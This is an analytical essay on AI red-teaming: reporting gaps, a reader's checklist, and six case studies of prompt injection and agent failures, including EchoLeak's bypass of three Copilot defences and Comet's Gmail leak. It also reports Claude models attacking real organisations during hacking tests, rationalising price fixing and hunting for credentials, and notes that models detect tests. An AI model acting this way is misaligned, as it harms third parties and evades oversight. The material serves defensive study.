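Testers have no common standard for what to publish. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six well-known exercises, mostly run by AI companies. Only three published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found, and only one released its full set of 38,961 attacks. None gave its complete cost. All six found problems, but the public accounts often left out how the developer had dealt with them, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the fixes were good enough.

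Their survey also found that some testers with little time kept attacking the same area because harmful answers were easy to get there. Harder areas may have gone completely untested. Feffer and colleagues therefore want testers to report any significant risk they knowingly left untested, as the shop's firm should do for everything outside the scope.

The survey ends in a bank of questions for before, during and after a test. Several of them go beyond what the shop's report would contain if it listed only success rates:

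- Why did the testers choose these weaknesses over others, and how much risk had the owner decided to accept beforehand?
- Which safeguards were already in place?
- Who was on the team, what expertise did they have, and what blind spots might they share?
- How much time, computing and money did the test use?
- Who will make each repair, who will check that it works, and what happens if nobody does?
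- What does the report withhold, and why?

The owner should decide what risk is acceptable before the test begins. Otherwise it is tempting to decide that whatever the testers found is acceptable.

A report on the shop's agent should also have an entry for each stage of a computer-security test, even if the entry is "not done". These stages include planning and scanning, which Sinha and colleagues found missing from papers on AI red-teaming, and an analysis of the weaknesses before the attack. Besides the version and settings, *SoK* suggests recording the policies in force, the list of tools and the limits on how often anyone can use the system. With those details, a second firm could repeat the test.

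Sinha and colleagues also say that testers have to demonstrate each weakness and present its risk fairly, and that the owner has to work with them on repairs. The two should agree on who will inform anyone else affected, because a flaw in one product often exists in others. After researchers reported a weakness that let people extract a model's training data, OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

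Publishing the full table would also help attackers by showing them which routes are untested. The shop should get the complete table, and an insurer or business customer could read it under a confidentiality agreement. A public summary can omit the routes but give the number of cells the testers tried and the kinds of loss they didn't test.

### Checklist for reading someone else's report

- What is the coverage figure a percentage of, and who chose that denominator?
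- Which entry points and losses did nobody test, and does the report give a reason?
- Where did the testers adapt their attacks, and how many attempts did they make in each place?
- If the report calls an attack impossible, who tried it directly, and when?
- Which model version, instructions, tools and permissions did the test cover, and what has changed since?
- Did each repair remove the cause or only block one attack, and who retested it?
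- Did a different kind of team, or a set of planted faults, provide any check on the testers themselves?
- What does the report leave out, and who made that decision?

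## Whether the tests find the failures that matter

Every attack in the shop's coverage table came from someone's guess about what might go wrong. Six real failures from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to check those guesses against.

| Case | What failed | Class known before? | Who found it | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | An e-mail could make the assistant leak company data | Yes | Outside researchers | Unclear, though Microsoft had defences against this class |
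| Comet, Perplexity's browser | A web page could make the assistant leak private data | Yes | Hired testers, then a competitor's researchers | Yes, three months earlier |
| Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant | An outsider could read and change the database | Yes, for decades | A security start-up's program | Internal scans reportedly found nothing |
| Cline, a coding agent | A planted message helped an attacker publish an unauthorised version | Yes | A researcher, then the attacker | The researcher had a working demonstration |
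| Claude models in hacking tests | Models attacked real organisations | In milder forms | Anthropic | Yes, but not under these conditions |
| Binance theft | Intruders used the company's own AI tool to reach more computers | All but the use of the AI tool | The intruders | None reported |

### EchoLeak and its three defences

Microsoft 365 Copilot reads an employee's mail and files to answer questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could send the employee an e-mail with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, the answer could send confidential details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

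Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but that is only mildly reassuring because a victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft had clearly expected such attacks, since it had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a rule that allowed images only from approved addresses. The researchers got past all three. The filter missed some ways of writing a link, and one approved service could pass requests on to other addresses.

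Some invented numbers show why three defences may protect less than they seem to. Suppose that each one stops 90% of the ideas an attacker tries, independently of the others. An attacker who must beat all three with a single guess needs, on average,

$$\frac{1}{0.1^3} = 1{,}000$$

tries. One who can work on each defence separately needs about ten tries for each, or 30 in all. People who have their own copy of a product can often see how far an attack got, which puts them closer to the second position. Testers should work in the same way.

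It is unclear whether Microsoft's red team had tried this combination. The team had certainly tested other copilots by then.

### A browser that passed through a test

Comet is the most informative of the six cases because the earlier test is public. Perplexity, an AI search company, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the browser before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that the testers found four techniques in April 2025. In every attack they built from these, a user asked for a summary of a hostile page, and the user's Gmail messages went to the attacker.

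One attack worked only because the testers had made spelling mistakes in it. When they corrected the mistakes, the agent identified the text as fraudulent and ignored it. A tester who tried only the correctly spelled version would have recorded the attack as a failure, so testers have good reason to try several versions of an attack before giving up on it.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company close the gaps before launch. But on 25 July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, hijacked the released Comet through the same feature, page summaries. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, showed that an attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. A later one seemed to work on 13 August, but tests after Brave published its findings showed that this kind of attack still sometimes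 worked.

The hired testers found the right class of attack, the right route and much the same cause as Chaikin and Sahib did, so the audit did not fail. Trail of Bits traced the flaws to the agent's treatment of outside content as trustworthy, and recommended a clear boundary between instructions and content. Chaikin and Sahib likewise found that Comet passed page text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. Perplexity may well have blocked every attack in the audit without removing the flaw that made them possible.

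Perplexity could not have eliminated prompt injection completely. In October 2025, its own security team called prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry, according to PPC Land. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, found more flaws in Comet and other AI browsers and described the problem as systemic. Still, Perplexity could have limited the damage. Both sets of researchers recommend restricting the agent's permissions, and Brave's researchers ask why a browser needs to be able to open someone's e-mail to summarise a discussion page.

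### Old flaws around new models

More than 43,000 employees of the consulting firm McKinsey use its internal AI platform, Lilli. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, an autonomous program from the start-up CodeWall attacked the platform on 28 February 2026 without a password. Within two hours, the program had used SQL injection to gain the ability to read and change the production database. McKinsey's programmers had protected one part of each request against SQL injection but missed another, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*.

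According to CodeWall, McKinsey's assistant, Lilli, had been in use for more than two years and the firm's own scanners had found nothing. CodeWall sells continuous automated attacks, so its account also promotes its product. Kiledjian (2026) considers the flaw credible but does not think the evidence fully supports the claimed scale, which includes tens of millions of conversations. Even if the flaw exposed less than CodeWall claims, testers who only chatted with the assistant would have missed the worst problem in the system.

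Cline is an AI agent whose developers used an AI model to sort bug reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown attacker obtained credentials for publishing Cline by combining a prompt injection in that workflow with a weakness in the software-building process. On 17 February 2026, the attacker released a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, which users had not asked for. Cline's developers described OpenClaw as non-malicious, withdrew the release the same day and found no evidence that user data had leaked.

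LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. The number of affected people may be smaller, because one developer can download a program several times.

A security researcher had found this flaw before the attack. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that the attacker spotted the researcher's demonstration before its intended publication and copied it. A finding protects nobody until the owner acts on it, and it can help an attacker if it leaks first. The shop's log of every test attempt will contain working attacks, so the shop should restrict access to it as carefully as it does to the order database.

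The weak point was also easy to leave out of a test's scope, because a company that commissions a test of its coding agent may not think of the AI helper that sorts its bug reports. The company should ask its programmers for a list of such helpers, including any they set up for themselves.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the exchange's initial report. In June, an engineer downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the hackers knew who worked on the wallets that hold the currency.

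According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), another engineer who was looking for a new job had several rounds of interviews with an invented company, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the hackers used the engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. They began emptying the wallets nine days later and were still making transfers nearly four hours after the first. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

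In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal argues that the AI tool was the only new part of the attack. The other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, were classic techniques that needed no AI. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but this judgement fits the sequence of events that Binance published.

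Neither Segal nor Reuters explains what the tool did. It may have followed injected instructions. But the hackers were working from an employee's computer, so they may have asked for something the tool would have given any employee. A prompt-injection test would not reveal the second weakness, because the tool would be working as designed. None of these accounts mentions an earlier test of the tool.

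This case shows a gap in the shop's scope, which left out dishonest employees. A thief who takes over an honest employee's computer has the same access a dishonest employee would have, so trusting the staff is not a good enough reason to leave this threat out. In a second engagement, the testers could log in to the test copy as an ordinary support worker and ask the agent for large refunds, a colleague's files and changes to the help documents. The agent should not be able to do anything the worker could not do without it.

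### What Anthropic's tests did not anticipate

The sixth case involves a model's own conduct. The Claude models attacked real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic says that it did not anticipate the incidents in its pre-release testing and that other gaps probably remain.

Anthropic also says that no earlier hacking exercise had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was simulated or real with a task that had no permitted solution. To include that combination, its staff would have had to imagine one of their own tests going wrong in both ways at once.

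Models had behaved in similar ways before. In an earlier business simulation, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices, although it had previously called the practice unethical. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, had recklessly searched for users' credentials. The tests had therefore shown the tendency, but not how far models would take it in runs of 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic has since added to its tests a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. That should catch the same failure if it recurs, but it doesn't help find failures under conditions nobody has thought of. Anthropic calls it an open research problem to design tests that give a representative picture of how a model will behave in use.

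### Do exercises look for the wrong things?

In almost every case, specialists already knew the class of failure. The Singapore Consensus report of July 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, concludes that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The cases mostly fit that conclusion. But "prompt injection" is such a broad class that nearly any attack on an agent's instructions will count as known. Microsoft knew about the class and still didn't know which links its filter would miss.

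Much published red-teaming looks for a model writing something forbidden, but none of the six failures was of that kind. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four well-known collections of test material for language models, ranging from 500 entries to about 38,000. In all four, harm means objectionable text. A model could pass all of those tests and still run inside a system like Lilli's.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have caused public controversy. They base this on their reading of earlier research, not on a count of exercises. The pressure towards measurable harms is easy to see, because a program can count thousands of forbidden answers overnight but not how often employees keep quiet about a mistake. Segal points out, without claiming that this happened at Binance, that an engineer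 who ran malware during a secret job application has a personal reason not to report it. Segal proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports, a remedy that attacking a model would not have suggested.

They also object to assuming that every threat comes from a hostile outsider, because that leaves out harm to ordinary users. One study they cite found that language models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements than speakers of standard American English. The shop's agent might be more suspicious of an honest refund request written in clumsy English. A test for theft would not show this, but the shop could check by sending the same request in several styles.

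The comparison with the six cases is somewhat unfair to jailbreak tests. All six are security failures or accidents, and a list that included misuse would look different. The Singapore Consensus reports a steep rise in misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, and this misuse often depends on output the model should have refused to produce. Tests of whether a model will help with weapons are also meant to prevent rare and very severe events, so the absence of such events from a list of six cases is no evidence that the tests are wasted.

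### Security theatre

In their 2024 survey of red-teaming exercises, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues make the broader criticism that red-teaming can be *security theatre*, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they object to presenting it as an answer to every possible risk while its public definitions remain so vague.

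The charge is therefore mostly about what people claim based on a test. A company can truthfully announce that experts spent months attacking its product without revealing what they were allowed to test, what they found or what it fixed. Comet shows how a milder version of this can happen without dishonesty. When Trail of Bits published its account of the audit in February 2026, it included Polley's remark about closing the gaps before launch but did not mention that Brave had found the same class of attack in the released browser. Someone who read only that account would probably think the problem was solved.

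Clean results can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly do this, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This matters much more for a model's conduct than for the shop's refund cap, which works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

Defenders of red-teaming reply that its purpose is to discover flaws, not to certify that a system is safe. Microsoft's red team describes its work as never finished. Red-teaming has a strong record of finding flaws, both in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed and in Gray Swan's contests. In the cases above, people looking for flaws found those in Copilot, Comet and Lilli before any known theft, though some worked without the owner's invitation.

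This is a good defence of paying for tests, but it limits what an owner can conclude from the results. Suppose that half of all agents are dangerous, meaning that an injected instruction could cause a serious loss. Suppose also that a short test finds some prompt injection in 95% of the dangerous agents and 85% of the others. After a finding, the chance that an agent is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.85} \approx 53\%,$$

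hardly more than before the test. After a clean result it is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.15} = 25\%.$$

A clean result is good news, but one in four agents that get one are still dangerous. If testers do find an injection, the owner learns almost nothing about the danger from that alone, because testers find injections in nearly every agent. The owner learns much more from what the injected instruction could make the agent do, such as issue a $200 refund or reveal every customer's address.

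### Why counting incidents does not settle it

Counting how many of the failed systems had been tested could be a misleading way to settle the dispute, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent with one serious flaw. Of these companies, 900 commission a test, and 80% of the tests lead to a repair. Attackers then find half of the remaining flaws.

| | Companies | Flaws left | Incidents | Incident rate |
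|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 900 | 180 | 90 | 10% |
| Untested | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The tests cut the risk of an incident by four fifths, even though nearly two thirds of the 140 incidents happen at companies that tested. Someone who saw only the share of incidents at tested companies might conclude that the tests are useless. Incident shares can also make useless tests look effective. If only 100 of the 1,000 companies tested and the tests achieved nothing, 90% of incidents would still happen at untested companies.

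To avoid both mistakes, researchers would need to know how many companies test and how many failures the tests prevent. Companies have little reason to publish the second figure. If Microsoft's own staff had found EchoLeak before release, outsiders would probably never have heard of it. While explaining the attack it had not stopped, Binance did say that it had blocked 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026.

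The incidents that do become public are not a fair sample either. Security companies publicise flaws partly to attract customers, and a flaw in a famous product attracts more. A small shop that loses $200 to each of thirty thieves may not notice or tell anyone. Even for AI-generated scams and fraud, which are well documented, Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

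Comparing companies that test with similar ones that don't would be better evidence, but only if the two groups really are similar. Those that pay for tests may be larger, and so more attractive to thieves. They may also be more careful in general, or keep better logs and therefore notice more incidents. Choosing at random which companies get a test would remove these differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need roughly

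$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

companies, where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two incident rates. If testing halved the yearly rate of serious incidents from 2% to 1%, the study would need about 2,300 companies in each group.

A smaller study could measure successful attacks by a hired team, which would be more common than real incidents. Researchers could pay for tests and repairs at half of the companies, then have an independent team attack all of them with the same budget. If the team broke into 60% of the untested systems and 40% of the tested ones, about 95 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference. An industry coalition could organise the study. The result would show whether tests make systems harder to break, though not how much money they save.

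### How well tests do, by kind of failure

Testers are good at finding weaknesses to planted instructions. Those who attacked Comet before its launch found them by several methods, and Kroll's testers find them routinely. But a test can't show that a repair will stop the next attack of the same kind. Comet's makers needed several attempts at a repair, even with a competitor's researchers checking their work.

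Tests can give definite answers about *ordinary software flaws and missing limits* if the scope includes the surrounding software. Lilli's database and the shop's refund cap are both examples. A scanner alone may miss an uncommon variant, and testers who work only through the chat window will miss nearly all of these problems.

*Attacks that pass through several systems* are harder to test for. The Binance theft took five months from the first infected computer to the last transfer, and no ten-day engagement can reproduce that. Testers can save time by starting partway through, with a computer they treat as already compromised. They will still miss any helper program left off the test list, as Cline's bug-report sorter might have been.

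Tests have a poor record of finding failures that occur in long runs without an attacker. Anthropic had seen mild recklessness in its models and was still surprised by a severe case. Longer trials under realistic conditions should help, but testers have to think of those conditions first. Until the tests improve, limiting what a model can access is better protection than relying on a good test result.

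Security tests are worst at finding unintended harm, such as unfair refusals, and habits inside the company, such as hiding mistakes. Few exercises look for either. The shop can learn more about unfair refusals by reading customers' complaints and having a person check a sample of the agent's refund decisions every month.
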